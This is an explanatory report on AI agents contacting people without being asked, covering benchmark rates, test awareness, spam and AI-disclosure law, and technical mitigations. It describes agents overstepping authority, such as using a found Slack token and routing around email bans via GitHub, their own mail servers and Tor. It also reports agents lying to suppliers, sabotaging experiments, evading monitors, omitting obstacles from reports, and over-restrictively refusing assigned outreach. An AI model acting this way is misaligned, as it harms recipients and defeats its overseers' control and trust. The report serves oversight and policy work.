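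AuthorizationBench has 286 tasks modelled on 44 real incidents in which agents exceeded their authority. According to the summary of its results in *DelegationBench* (2026), agents exceeded their authority in 10.5% to 26.6% of runs, and did so more often under ordinary pressure than under prompt injection attacks. Agents that asked the user before acting overstepped less often. These rates include many kinds of overstepping besides sending messages.

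### What developers have measured in real use

During Anthropic's internal trials of Opus 4.6, the model needed information from the company's knowledge base but had no tool to search it. It found a Slack access token on the computer it was using and posted a question to a help bot from its user's account, in a public channel where colleagues could read it. This incident closely resembles the simulated ones, since the model sent a message to get something it needed but lacked.

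Anthropic's staff reported this case, but one reported incident does not show how many there were. No developer has published a rate, which would be the number of messages nobody requested divided by the number of tasks in which an agent could have sent one.

The closest published measurement comes from a study in which Anthropic judged 0.8% of its customers' agent actions irreversible. About 73% of tool calls in the same data appeared to have a person involved in some way, and about 80% had at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or an approval step. But an email to a customer counts as irreversible whether or not anyone asked for it, so most of the 0.8% may have been actions the operators wanted.

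It also matters whether a rate is measured per action or per task. If an agent takes 50 actions per task and 0.8% of its actions are irreversible, about a third of its tasks will include at least one, assuming they are evenly spread. During the trial use of Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, Anthropic found through monitoring that the model circumvented restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its responses. The same caution applies to this figure because a long task can contain hundreds of responses.

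Press reports and incident databases cannot show how often agents write to outsiders unasked. They collect cases that somebody noticed, recognised as the work of a machine and thought worth reporting. A thank-you note to Rob Pike meets all three conditions, but a supplier who gets an odd question from a customer's address will probably just answer it. One unproven claim can also produce many articles, as the Reddit user's story about ChatGPT and the FBI did. Above all, these sources do not record how many agents had a mail account and wrote to nobody, so if reported cases double in a year, that could mean agents are behaving worse or only that there are twice as many of them.

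### Whether a model behaves the same outside a test

A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. In the AI Security Institute's tests for the Opus 4.6 system card, Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested in 2.3% of interactions, compared with about 11% for its two predecessors. But when the Institute showed it two conversations and asked which was a test, it was right 80% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Apollo Research saw an early version of Opus 4.6 speculate openly and often about being tested, but declined to formally assess the model because it did not expect to learn much without substantial further experiments.

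It is harder to say how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. Anthropic suppressed the internal activity that it associates with being tested and concluded that Opus 4.6 would behave only slightly worse without that activity. In a scenario that Lynch and colleagues studied, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged an experiment in 7 of the 12 runs where it mentioned a possible test and in 4 of the 8 where it did not. These numbers are small and concern sabotage, not email, but they give no sign that recognising a test makes a model safer. A model can also mistake a real situation for a test, as an agent apparently did in the AI Security Institute's 122 runs when it treated real maintainers as part of an exercise.

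The choice of scenario probably distorts the figures more. Many of these tests use an automated auditor, a model that plays the user and invents the surroundings. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) found that the results can depend on the background material the auditor receives. The wording of the prompt matters too. Real users seldom list what an agent may do, and *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) points out that if a test prompt does, the test no longer measures whether the agent can work out its limits for itself.

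The whistleblowing tests therefore predict little about a typical week in an office. Even a model that reports 90% of the crimes it finds will send few such emails in companies where it finds none. The tests with missing files are more informative because agents routinely encounter those errors. Their results also match what has happened outside the laboratory, including the Slack message. Vending-Bench has also had some predictive success. About two months after its publication, the shopkeeping agent in Anthropic's office tried to email security staff.

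### Whether newer models do this less

Some newer models report wrongdoing more often than their predecessors. Anthropic found whistleblowing extremely rare in Opus 4.6 across about 2,400 test conversations, but slightly more common than in Opus 4.5. It occurred only where a large organisation was deliberately hiding serious harm, such as the contamination of a public water supply. Anthropic still calls the behaviour unintended and advises against giving the model powerful tools in settings where it might come across evidence of such wrongdoing. The reporting rate rose from a small percentage in Gemini 2.5 Pro to more than 90% in Gemini 3.1 Pro.

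For later Claude models, Anthropic has published broader scores that combine many kinds of bad behaviour. In June 2026 it rated Claude Mythos 5's overall level of bad behaviour as low and similar to Opus 4.8's. A combined score can stay the same while one of its parts gets better or worse, so it doesn't show whether the models have become more or less likely to email outsiders unasked.

The results for errors are mixed too. Jha and colleagues found that, among OpenAI's models, five of the 13 unsafe behaviours increased steadily with capability, including searching a website far beyond what the task required. Contact with third parties was not among them, but a model that searches more widely is more likely to find a working address if it tries to write to someone.

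Newer models run the simulated shop better. Opus 4.6 achieved the best result so far on Vending-Bench 2, the successor to the test in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote to the FBI. The new system prompt told the model that it would be judged only on its final bank balance. According to Andon Labs, Opus 4.6 lied to suppliers about exclusivity, tried to fix prices with competitors, and promised a customer a $3.50 refund, then considered not answering her emails because she would "probably give up".

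## Consent, disclosure and the law on unwanted messages

Many of the emails described so far did harm beyond being unsolicited. The Christmas note to Rob Pike was polite, broadly accurate and open about coming from an AI. Willison still objected that no person had decided to take up Pike's time, while Binksmith thought the note wasted very little of it. Whether such a message wrongs anyone depends on four separate complaints, about consent, effort, sincerity and accountability. Some messages are open to only one or two of them.

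### Writing to people who did not ask

Pike had never agreed to hear from an AI, but hardly anyone agrees to a stranger's first letter before it arrives. Requiring prior consent would end most correspondence between strangers, which some people would miss. In a Hacker News discussion of *Why I email complete strangers*, one reader says they really enjoy random emails from people who have read their posts. Another says such emails always end in a sales pitch, and is now afraid to answer anyone who praises their blog. Some people, including Henry Shevlin, have also replied with interest to emails from agents.

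The objection is stronger when it is about why the recipient made the address available. A professor whose address is on a university page expects letters about the professor's work. The Opus agent found Pike's address by adding ".patch" to the web address of a code contribution, which makes GitHub display the author's email. A commenter in a Hacker News thread that benatkin started calls this abuse of a glitch and says it would be scummy even if a person had done it. "Glitch" is too strong, since programmers' tools routinely record an address with each contribution, but the address is there to show who wrote the code rather than to invite thank-you notes.

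Anti-spam organisations also consider volume. Spamhaus, which publishes blocklists for mail providers, defines spam as unsolicited bulk email, however useful the content. emailexpert's *When AI Kindness Feels Like Spam* applies that standard and classes the Village's emails as textbook spam. The industry group M3AAWG focuses on deceptive practices, such as using web domains that imitate somebody else's. The article argues that the agents also broke M3AAWG's guidance, because they "simulated engagement" when they checked the Sent folder. This argument is unconvincing, because simulated engagement usually means faking signs that recipients want the mail, and the agents only looked at their own sent mail.

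Agents also make it harder to say what counts as bulk mail. They can word every message differently, and if Jeff Sebo's 40 emails came from 40 different agents, he received bulk mail even though each agent sent him only one message.

### What a few emails a day add up to

A commenter in suralind's Hacker News thread says the email to Pike caused "zero harm to anyone". Reading one short email does take very little time. But suppose many agents act on that reasoning, each sending three emails a day, and a recipient needs 30 seconds to open, understand and delete each one. Each recipient then loses, on average, 90 seconds a day multiplied by the number of agents and divided by the number of recipients.

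| Agents | People they write to | Emails per person per day | Time per person per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 77,508 (iLands in October 2026) | 1,000,000 | 0.2 | 7 seconds |
| 77,508 | 10,000 | 23 | 12 minutes |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 3 | 1.5 minutes |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 300 | 2.5 hours |

The three emails and the 30 seconds are assumptions, and nobody has published how many emails iLands agents send. The result depends at least as much on how widely the agents spread their emails as on how many agents there are. Because iLands agents often pick the same people, the rows with 10,000 recipients are more realistic for somebody like Sebo. In the last row, no agent has sent more than three emails that day, so each agent's own messages take up almost no time.

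The time a reader spends on an email is also worth more than the email costs to send. An average iLands agent costs 23 cents a day, so if it sends three emails in a day, each costs at most 8 cents. At $30 an hour, 30 seconds of a reader's time is worth 25 cents.

Recipients can delete most junk mail after reading the subject line, which takes perhaps three seconds and would cut the worst case to a quarter of an hour. Better-written emails from agents may take longer to dismiss. In September 2026 an iLands agent called Christopher emailed Kgomo about Kgomo's publishing tool, Caveat. The agent argued that Caveat's real competitor was the publishing program Ghost, not the newsletter service Substack, and offered a two-to-three-page memo on the subject within 72 hours. Kgomo found that he had to evaluate an argument about his own work before he could dismiss the email, whereas an irrelevant pitch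 would have been quicker to reject.

### Thanks that nobody felt

A thank-you note implies that somebody is grateful. One commenter in benatkin's thread refuses to call the email to Pike a thank-you because no one had decided to thank him. suralind compares the email to a pay rise at a company where their mother worked. Some employees got an extra 2 złoty a month, about half a dollar, which felt like an insult.

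benatkin defends the note as a nice enough email that used "nascent AI emotions", and another commenter answers that there are no emotions in it, only maths. The email can't settle that question. A better defence is that people happily accept greeting cards with a verse some stranger wrote. But a friend chose the card and meant it for them. Even that is not always enough, as Willison notes in recalling the backlash against an advertisement in which Google's Gemini helped a child write to their hero. In that case the admiration belonged to the child, and only the wording came from a machine.

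Insincerity matters less when a message's content can be judged on its own. Shevlin could assess what Yue's agent wrote about his paper without knowing whether it was sincere, and a customer can judge a memo by its quality. Tailored sales letters fall in between. In *Laying it on thick*, the novelist Robin Sloan (2026) describes a growing number of emails that seem to come from a prompt to find 500 people and send each a customised message. He thinks they are worse than ordinary mass mailings because they are "fundamentally dishonest". Even if every sentence in such an email is true, the whole implies that somebody read the recipient's work and thought of them. The senders Sloan describes at least asked for the emails to be sent. When an agent picks the recipients itself, it may write to them without anyone on the sending side knowing.

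### Who answers for the message

When Christopher's email arrived, Kgomo wondered who would take responsibility for the exchange if he replied. An agent always has an operator, and a commenter in suralind's thread rightly insists that anyone who runs a program that can send email is responsible for what it sends. But that doesn't help a recipient who cannot find the operator, a problem that also arises with human spammers. The Village's emails were easier to attribute than most because they gave the project's web address, and Willison could trace them to Sage, but Tenner's operator has not been publicly identified.

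Of the four complaints, this is the easiest for a sender to fix. Kgomo proposes that an agent should disclose whose authority it is using, what that authority permits, and how to reach someone who can stop it or answer for it. An AI label and a name provide only part of this information.

The label by itself helps recipients decide how far to trust a message and how much effort to put into a reply. It would also have prevented any confusion that Mona's borrowed signatures might have caused at the Stockholm licensing office. However, it doesn't save the time a person spends reading before they reach it. The notice to Pike came below the signature, and Christopher mentioned being an AI in the third paragraph. A label in the subject line would be more useful, because recipients could filter on it.

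Senders have reasons not to disclose that a message comes from an AI agent. Tenner told Schneier that websites rejected it in the same way whether or not it declared itself a bot, and that every incentive therefore "points toward concealment". Mail filters that blocked only labelled messages would strengthen that incentive. Disclosure can also be part of the sales technique. Kgomo counts Christopher's candour and its assurance that "no is a complete answer" among the conventions of a considerate professional pitch, but they don't show whether the agent would have accepted a no.

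### Signing with the model's name

The email to Pike shows how a truthful label can mislead. The sender's name was "Claude Opus 4.5", and the address ended in agentvillage.org. Mail programs usually display the name more prominently than the address, and people assume the named sender is responsible for the message. Many people knew that Anthropic makes Claude but had never heard of Sage, so they blamed Anthropic.

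Other readers corrected them. One commenter on Hacker News began by explaining that the email was not from Anthropic. In suralind's thread, somebody still wrote that "some AI company" had told its technology to do good over the holidays, and someone replied that Sage is a small charity. One commenter wanted Anthropic to forbid customers from presenting their agents under its trademark. Another answered that the email did come from Claude, though not from Anthropic.

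Both statements about the email's origin are accurate, but a recipient who wants the emails to stop needs to know how to reach the operator. If the email had said "An AI agent run by Sage, using Claude" and given a contact address, Pike would have had the same information about the model and known to send his complaint to Sage. Christopher's footer, "Sent by an AI agent on iLands", names the platform but not the user who created the agent.

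### American law on spam and bots

In the *CAN-SPAM Act of 2003*, the US Congress cited an estimate that unsolicited commercial email had risen from 7% of all email in 2001 to more than half. It also found that recipients lose time on such mail and may overlook messages they want, which is the argument made above about how the burden of many messages adds up.

The act nevertheless does not require a recipient's consent, so a business may email strangers until they object. According to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the act, each email must have accurate sender information and an honest subject line, identify itself as an advertisement, and include a postal address and a way to opt out. The business must honour an opt-out within ten business days. The rules apply to single emails as well as mass mailings, including emails between businesses. Each violation can cost up to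 $53,088, and the FTC notes that compensation to consumers can include the value of their lost time. Ordinary recipients can't sue under the act.

These duties cover only commercial email, meaning email whose primary purpose is to advertise or promote a commercial product or service. A link to a company's website doesn't by itself make a message commercial. The thank-you notes therefore fall almost entirely outside the act, even though they mentioned the AI Village and carried the name of a product that Anthropic sells.

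The federal act leaves state spam laws in force mainly where they target falsehood or deception. In California, class actions have sought $1,000 per email, and Crowell & Moring's *Report as Spam?* warns that plaintiffs may sue the company that benefits from a campaign, regardless of who sent the emails.

State laws on bots are narrow. Those in California, Utah and Maine don't give people a general right to know that a machine has written to them. California's law, as enacted in 2018, forbids using a bot to deceive people online about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. A clear disclosure is enough to comply. The law defines "online" in terms of public-facing websites and applications, so it is doubtful whether it covers private email. Utah's and Maine's disclosure laws are both tied to dealings with consumers.

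### European rules

The EU's ePrivacy Directive requires a business to get a person's consent before emailing them marketing, except when it markets similar products to existing customers. Member states can set looser rules for marketing emails to companies.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) doesn't depend on whether a message is commercial. An email address that identifies a person is personal data. An organisation that collects one from a web page needs a legal basis for using it, such as a legitimate interest that the person's own interests do not outweigh. If it writes to that person, it has to say where it got the address no later than in the first message. People can also object to any use of their data for direct marketing. The regulation applies to some organisations outside the EU, but a single email from a US operator's agent would not necessarily bring that operator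 under it.

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act also requires providers to design AI systems that interact with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* confirms that this duty has applied since 2 August 2026. The later deadline of 2 December, for systems already on the market, applied only to a separate rule on machine-readable marking of AI-generated content.

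The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) apply the disclosure duty directly to agents. An agent must disclose both that it is artificial and on whose behalf it acts. If a provider cannot predict whether an agent will interact with people, the provider should build and instruct it to identify itself wherever such contact is reasonably likely. The Commission's example is an email with an AI label at the top. The duty applies even when the agent makes first contact, but only if the system is capable of a two-way exchange, so a system that can send mail but cannot process replies might be exempt.

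Under the Commission's guidelines, providers don't need to label messages that a person has properly reviewed and sent as the main correspondent, but it is not enough that someone could have intervened. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small firms. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation.

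### Three messages compared

The note to Pike, Christopher's offer of a memo and the appeal that asked Toby Ord to fund an agent's existence show how much depends on the purpose of a message. The table assumes that each goes to a private individual where the law in question applies:

| | Thank-you note | Offer of paid work | Appeal for money |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAN-SPAM | Outside the main duties | Needs an ad label, a postal address and an opt-out | Probably outside if it only asks for a gift |
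| California's bot law | Outside | Relevant only if the agent hides that it is an AI, and perhaps not to email | Outside unless it involves a sale |
| EU rule on marketing email | Probably outside | Needs prior consent | Depends on whether fundraising counts as marketing |
| GDPR | Applies to the address | Applies, with a right to object to marketing | Applies to the address |
| EU AI Act | Needs disclosure | Needs disclosure | Needs disclosure |

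The appeal for money is the hardest to classify. Under CAN-SPAM, the FTC asks whether a reasonable reader of the subject line or the body would conclude that the message mainly promotes a product or service. A plea for money to pay for computing does not meet that test, but it probably would if it also offered a research brief for $20. Fraud laws could still apply to an appeal that contained false claims about the agent's situation.

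US spam law imposes the most duties on the offer of work, which Kgomo found relevant enough to take seriously, and almost none on the thank-you note, which caused the most anger. Lawmakers in 2003 could reasonably assume that anyone who wrote to strangers in bulk was selling something, since people had little other reason to go to the trouble.

### The sender when no person chose the recipient

CAN-SPAM places most of its duties on whoever "initiates" an email, meaning anyone who originates or transmits it or procures somebody else to do so. More than one person can initiate the same message. An operator whose software sends an email can be said to originate or transmit it, and the definition does not require anyone to have chosen the recipient. Procuring fits less well, because it means paying or inducing another person, and an AI agent is not a person in law.

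The act exempts "routine conveyance", which protects a mail provider that automatically passes on its customers' messages. The exemption applies only where another person has identified the recipients or supplied their addresses. If an agent found the address itself, no other person supplied it, so a platform like iLands would have trouble claiming the exemption. It might share responsibility with the user who created the agent, though courts could read the act differently.

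The rule on misleading subject lines applies less easily to agents, because an operator breaks it only if they knew, or should have known from the circumstances, that the subject line was misleading. An operator who never reads an agent's emails could claim not to have known, though this gets harder after the first complaint.

The scope of an opt-out also depends on who the sender is. The act defines the sender as a person who initiates the message and whose product or service it promotes. If PawLogic is the sender, a single refusal covers the whole network, but if the sender is the user behind each iLands agent, a recipient may have to refuse tens of thousands of users one at a time.

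In the EU, the disclosure duty falls on the provider, which is whoever develops an agent, or has it developed, and puts it into service under its own name. For agents like those in the Village, the provider would seem to be Sage, not Anthropic. The Commission similarly holds that an organisation can have authority over an AI system without technical control of how it operates, as long as it decides what to use the system for. An operator therefore remains responsible even if it lets the agent choose whom to contact.

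### Research ethics and bystanders

Several operators, including Sage, describe their projects as experiments. One commenter in benatkin's thread argues that legitimate research would not affect real people without their consent, while another finds it absurd to require consent for a thank-you email. In suralind's thread, a commenter compares the Village to putting a poorly tested self-driving car into traffic. Carmakers don't ask every pedestrian for consent, but public authorities can set conditions for road tests. Sage, by contrast, needed no outside approval for the kindness goal.

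The Common Rule is the main set of US ethics rules for research on people. It binds research that federal agencies conduct or fund, and many universities apply it more widely, but a privately funded nonprofit can usually work outside it. Even where it applies, it protects only "human subjects". A living person becomes one when a researcher obtains information about them, for example by interacting with them, and then uses or analyses it. A recipient who deletes an agent's email gives the researcher almost nothing to analyse. Dan Abramov, who replied, is more likely to count as a human subject, because Sage's published summary of the week included his complaint. But Sage could argue that it was studying the agents, not Abramov.

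Princeton's ethics board accepted similar reasoning in 2021 for a study in which researchers at Princeton and Radboud University used invented names to send websites automated questions about how they handled privacy requests. The board concluded that the project was not human subjects research because it asked about the websites' practices, not the people who ran them. Some recipients feared legal action, and the researchers stopped the study and apologised. Rules designed around the people being studied may not cover others whom the study disturbs.

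The AI Act could leave people contacted by a research project's AI agent with less protection than a company's customers have. The Act excludes systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research, and the Commission gives the example of a study that tests whether people can tell an AI from a human in conversation. The exclusion does not override research ethics standards or data protection law. The Act also excludes testing before a product's release, but not tests in real-world conditions.

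AI Weirdness' *It's 11:00 pm. Do you know where your AI agent is?* says that an agent able to send real emails to real people "isn't sandboxed anymore". An ethics board that took this view would ask about the recipients before the experiment began, even if the researchers planned to study only the agent. It could require the researchers to recruit volunteers, limit the number of emails or give every recipient a person to contact.

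## Instructions, approval steps and technical limits

In December 2025, Sage told its agents to stop emailing strangers. An operator can also require an agent to ask for approval before it sends a message, or remove its ability to send messages. An instruction works only if the model follows it, and an approval step usually works only if the model recognises that it should ask. A block in the mail program or the network works regardless of what the model produces, as long as the agent has no way around it.

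### Telling an agent not to write

In the reply that Willison published, Binksmith wrote that Sage had added its rule to the agents' prompt and also sent it to them in a message. A chat message can be lost when an agent's history is condensed, as happened to Summer Yue's instruction to wait for approval. A rule in the system prompt is not lost this way because the prompt is included in every round, although the model can still fail to apply the rule.

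The ban on email did not change the agents' goal or how it was scored. They still needed people to confirm their acts of kindness, so they turned to GitHub, and Binksmith had to ban that too. They had also switched channels in October, from Reddit to email.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a similar tendency in office tasks where the model had just run into a barrier, such as an access-denied error or a content policy. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol looked for another way to complete the task in 64% of runs. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, did so in 19%. In a separate test, a reviewing model had refused an action and told the agent not to try anything substantially similar. Sol tried to get around that refusal in 5% of runs and Astra in none. The two tests used different barriers, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a refusal works better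 when it also covers the obvious substitutes.

Binksmith's first rule named only email. When an operator writes rules one channel at a time, the agent can still contact people through any channel the operator forgot. A rule against contacting, through any channel, anyone who had not contacted the agent first would have covered GitHub too. It would arguably not have covered the blog post about Scott Shambaugh, which attacked him but was not addressed to him.

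An agent whose mail account is removed may also find another way to send messages. If it has a browser, it can sign up for another webmail account, which is why Willison came to accept that Sage needed a prompt as well. Tenner, the agent that had to earn ten dollars, reported setting up its own mail server. AISI reports that during the British tests in July 2026, an agent used an online file-transfer service to send messages and files to real people. Removing the account still helps, because an agent often takes the easiest route that works, and signing up for a new account may involve a captcha or a phone number.

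Agents can also become less reliable at following instructions over a long series of tasks. In late September 2026 OpenAI launched "dots", always-on agents that run on GPT-6 Astra and follow up by text message, email and Slack. OpenAI tested them on chains of tasks in which their permissions changed without anyone telling them. It flagged moderate overstepping in 8.6% of samples with five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7% with ten. Most users might not have objected strongly to these actions, which included carrying information from one task into an unrelated one. In another test, the agents adapted correctly in all 17 cases where their permissions changed explicitly. The sample is small, but the results suggest that telling an agent about a new limit works better than expecting the agent to infer it.

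### Agents that stopped reaching out

By the summer of 2026, some Village agents had the opposite problem. Agents running GPT-5.6 models limited their own outreach more strictly than Sage's prompts did. One, running the small model GPT-5.6 Luna, filled its memory with rules against bothering or messaging anyone, even though its assigned goal at the time was outreach to other AI agents.

An agent's notes can make such caution worse. If an agent writes "do not message people" in its notes, it reads that rule at the start of every later session. It then messages nobody, so it never gets a friendly reply that might show that the rule is too strict. Training may matter too, because several GPT-5.6 agents behaved this way. Sage could test these explanations by giving a fresh copy of Luna the same goal and empty notes.

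OpenAI's safety tests would probably miss this failure. A model that never sent a message would get a perfect score for avoiding unauthorised communication, even if the user had asked it to write to twenty people. OpenAI mentions a related difficulty with its test of barriers. Astra looked for ways around them slightly less often when it had a simulated year to finish, but it also did less work on those tasks, which may fully explain the lower rate.

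### What developers' rules require

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish rules for their models and train the models to follow them. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) distinguishes misunderstanding a task from carrying it out badly. To avoid misunderstandings, the model should work out which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and ask where appropriate. In the chair-order example, opening the tracking page requires almost no assumptions, while writing to the supplier's chief executive requires several. The attack on Shambaugh closely fits one of OpenAI's examples of carrying out a task badly, which is sharing inaccurate and damaging information about a person that social media may then amplify.

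OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains the "chain of command", which determines whether instructions from OpenAI, developers or users take priority when they conflict. Recipients are not in the chain, so when Guido van Rossum wrote "Stop", a model following these rules would treat his reply as information about what he wanted, not as an order. Recipients are excluded because prompt injection would be trivial if anyone who sent an email could give an agent orders. But this also means a recipient's refusal doesn't bind the agent, so the operator has to tell the agent to respect refusals or rely on the model's judgement.

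Anthropic's constitution of January 2026 sets a higher standard for what a model does on its own judgement than for what it is instructed to do, and this counts particularly against unrequested contact. A model has more latitude to write 500 tailored letters if its user ordered them than if the letters were its own idea. The distinction matters little to the recipients, although they can hold a person responsible if a user ordered the letters.

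### How often agents ask

In some products, a program enforces the approval step. In OpenAI's, much of the work falls to the model, which has to recognise that an action needs approval. OpenAI gives it a confirmation policy, a set of instructions on when to ask, and has published how often its models do so in tests:

| Model | Asked before actions that need approval | Asked before high-stakes messages |
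|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent (July 2025) | 91.0% | 99.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 94% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 94% | 98% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | 93% | 99% |

The figures for ChatGPT agent come from its system card, where OpenAI says 91.0% is too low because the test wrongly counted some successes as failures. The others come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). The tests may have changed between the two cards, but there is no sign of much progress in that year.

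Failures to ask add up even at a rate of 93%, because an agent often takes several such actions for one user. If each failure is independent of the others, the chance of at least one unapproved action in ten is about 52%. At the 99% rate for high-stakes messages, it is about 10%. An assistant's letter to an embassy would probably count as high-stakes, but a thank-you note to a programmer probably would not, because little can go wrong for the user. The 93% rate is therefore the better guide to emails like the one Rob Pike received.

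These tests also seem to have been fairly easy. For the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI built harder ones with messaging, email and sales software, in which instructions were ambiguous, files or contacts resembled each other, and permissions were complicated. Every task could still be completed safely. OpenAI then counted how often each model communicated with outsiders without authorisation, with and without the confirmation policy in its instructions:

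| Model | Without the policy | With the policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 15.6% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 10.6% | 6.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.9% | 8.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.7% | 1.4% |

Sol asked for approval before sending 99% of high-stakes messages in the July test, but it contacted outsiders without authorisation in 8.4% of these harder tasks, even though it had been given the policy. A model can reliably ask before sending obviously important messages and still send more ordinary ones without authorisation. OpenAI designed the harder tasks to provoke mistakes, so 8.4% is not the rate in normal use.

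The policy cut Sol's unauthorised purchases much more sharply, from 38.0% to 7.4%, probably because purchases are easier to recognise. Nearly all of them end with a payment, so "ask before you pay" covers them. Messages are part of most office work, and the policy requires approval only for certain ones, so the model has to judge from the recipient and the text whether a message needs approval.

Changing the model made a bigger difference than the policy did. Even without the policy, Astra contacted outsiders far less often than Sol did with it. OpenAI trained Astra to be careful with consequential actions, but the models also differ in other ways, so the training may not explain the whole difference. The further drop from 1.7% to 1.4% is small enough to be due to chance.

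OpenAI's newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of this general kind. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, expects such tests to become more misleading over time, so he reads similar scores as a sign that OpenAI is losing ground. OpenAI's own findings give his worry some support, since GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor. Those findings do not show that it would write to more strangers outside a test.

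### Users who approve without reading

OpenAI's rates measure whether the agent asks for approval, but the protection also depends on whether the user reads the request. If an agent asks before 99% of messages but its user reads only half of the requests, the user can stop at most about half of the unwanted messages. Raising the agent's rate from 99% to 100% would hardly help this user.

Someone who has approved forty sensible messages has little reason to read the next one closely, though how often people approve emails without reading them does not seem to have been measured. Each additional request makes careful reading less likely, so requiring approval for every message may catch fewer bad ones than requiring it only for new recipients. The content of the request also matters. "Send email?" gives the user almost nothing to judge by, whereas the address, the full text and the reason for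 writing would have revealed most of the problems in the Heifer emails, such as an endorsement the charity never gave.

The user also relies on the agent to describe the situation honestly. According to Mowshowitz's summary of OpenAI's findings, both GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of reports on their work. A user who isn't told that the recipient has already declined may approve a follow-up they would otherwise have stopped.

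When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent in 2025, it included a feature called Watch Mode to keep the user present. If the agent was logged into an email or bank account in its visual browser, Watch Mode paused it whenever the user became inactive or left the conversation. Watch Mode can establish that the user's window is open, but not that they are paying attention. It is also poorly suited to products that work while their users are away. OpenAI lets users set a finished ChatGPT agent task to repeat daily, weekly or monthly, and a task that runs at five in the morning may have to wait hours for the user to respond.

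In a draft-only mode, the agent writes the message and leaves it in a folder for the user to send. If the user ignores the folder, nothing is sent, whereas a user who clicks through approval requests without reading them sends every message. Sending each draft is extra work, so the user may stop using the agent for routine mail. The mode also needs a mail tool that cannot send, because in an ordinary Gmail page the Send button sits below the draft and only the model's instructions keep the agent from clicking it.

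A second model can also do the approving. OpenAI's Auto-review, which was first built for its coding agents and then adapted for dots, checks certain actions before they happen and can block them. OpenAI tested it on records of employees' dots, edited to make an action improper, for example by deleting the sentence in which the user allowed it. The test had 30 such cases for each kind of harm, including unauthorised messages. Auto-review generally did well, but slightly less well when it was unclear whether the user had authorised the action. This is a serious limitation for preventing unrequested contact, which usually starts from an unclear request. However, a second model does not become less careful through boredom, and it can leave the user with fewer requests to read.

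### Limits outside the model

An operator can restrict what an agent's computer can send. At launch, ChatGPT agent could make only GET requests for images and certain datasets from its terminal, a window for typed commands. A GET request asks a server for a page or a file. Submitting a form or posting a comment normally requires a different kind of request, and sending email requires a connection to a mail server, so the agent could do none of these from the terminal. The restriction did not apply to the agent's visual browser, where it could still click Send. OpenAI relied on confirmations and Watch Mode there.

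After the July incident, AISI announced similar changes. It is building fine-grained network controls into its simulated networks, as it had already done for all its other tests, and staff will have to justify giving an agent internet access instead of granting it by default. It is also adding real-time monitoring that can block actions outside a test's scope. The unusual traffic that exposed the agent in July was data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The agent had used Tor to get past some of GitHub's network restrictions. If it had used only ordinary web traffic, it might have gone unnoticed for longer.

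AISI now argues that containment should not depend on the model following its limits. That is sound advice for a hacking test, where the agent mostly needs to download files. It is harder to apply to an agent that runs a shop, because the agent has to register with suppliers and answer customers, and most of the sites it needs for this also let it write to strangers.

A list of permitted recipients is more precise. A program checks the address on each outgoing email against the list and holds the message back if the address is missing. Sage could have enforced its December rule this way by allowing only addresses that had already written to the agent. The Village agents type into Gmail's own page, so the check would have to run in the mail service, and it would not cover a second account with another provider. A list also doesn't stop unwanted messages to people on it. In the citizenship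 example, the consular officer's address was already in the user's mailbox, so a list drawn from the user's contacts would have let the letter through.

A cap of three messages a day per agent would have prevented Claude Haiku 4.5 from sending 31 emails on 23 December. But ten agents could still have sent 120 emails over the four days, and the cap would have allowed the note to Pike, who was Claude Opus 4.5's third recipient on Christmas Day. For a large network such as iLands, a limit on how many agents may write to the same person would be more effective. If all 40 emails Jeff Sebo received in a week came from different agents, a cap of one message per agent would have stopped none of them, while a limit of one new sender per recipient would have stopped 39.

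Logs let people notice a pattern early if someone reads them, but they do not stop a message from being sent. The Village's public logs recorded dozens of emails on Monday 22 December, but Sage's rule did not come until Friday. OpenAI automatically monitors GPT-6 Astra whenever it uses tools, which covers far more activity than people could read. However, OpenAI also reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to write down incriminating reasoning, and that Astra can sometimes evade the monitors when testers instruct it to. Unrequested emails are easier to monitor than many other kinds of misbehaviour because a monitor can check the message itself against the user's request, without relying on the agent's reasoning.

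### Filters at the other end

*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a paper published by OpenAI, considers an agent that makes a mistaken purchase from an airline. According to the paper, the company that deployed the agent could have prevented the mistake by requiring approval, the user by refusing to let the agent buy things, and the airline by insisting on a person's consent. For unwanted email, the recipient and the mail provider are in the airline's position, and they can protect themselves without knowing who runs the agent.

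Email providers have long used volume and repetition to recognise junk mail, and agents weaken both signals. Sloan suspects that people who send tailored promotions tell an AI to use their own email accounts. Each message then comes from a real person's address and goes to only one recipient. In an article about sales outreach, Fast Company calls rules from Google and Yahoo a positive first step, but rules aimed at mass senders would not affect an agent that sends three emails in a morning.

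Recipients can also use AI to read their mail. In *AI Agents Are Talking to Each Other Through Email*, Leal (2026) describes running automated outreach while another agent sorted his inbox, and realising that AI was now both writing such messages and deciding whether a person should see them. Filtering saves the reader time, but a filter that screens out machine-written text will also hide letters from people who used AI to correct their English. It would probably also hide a genuine warning from an agent that had found a security problem.

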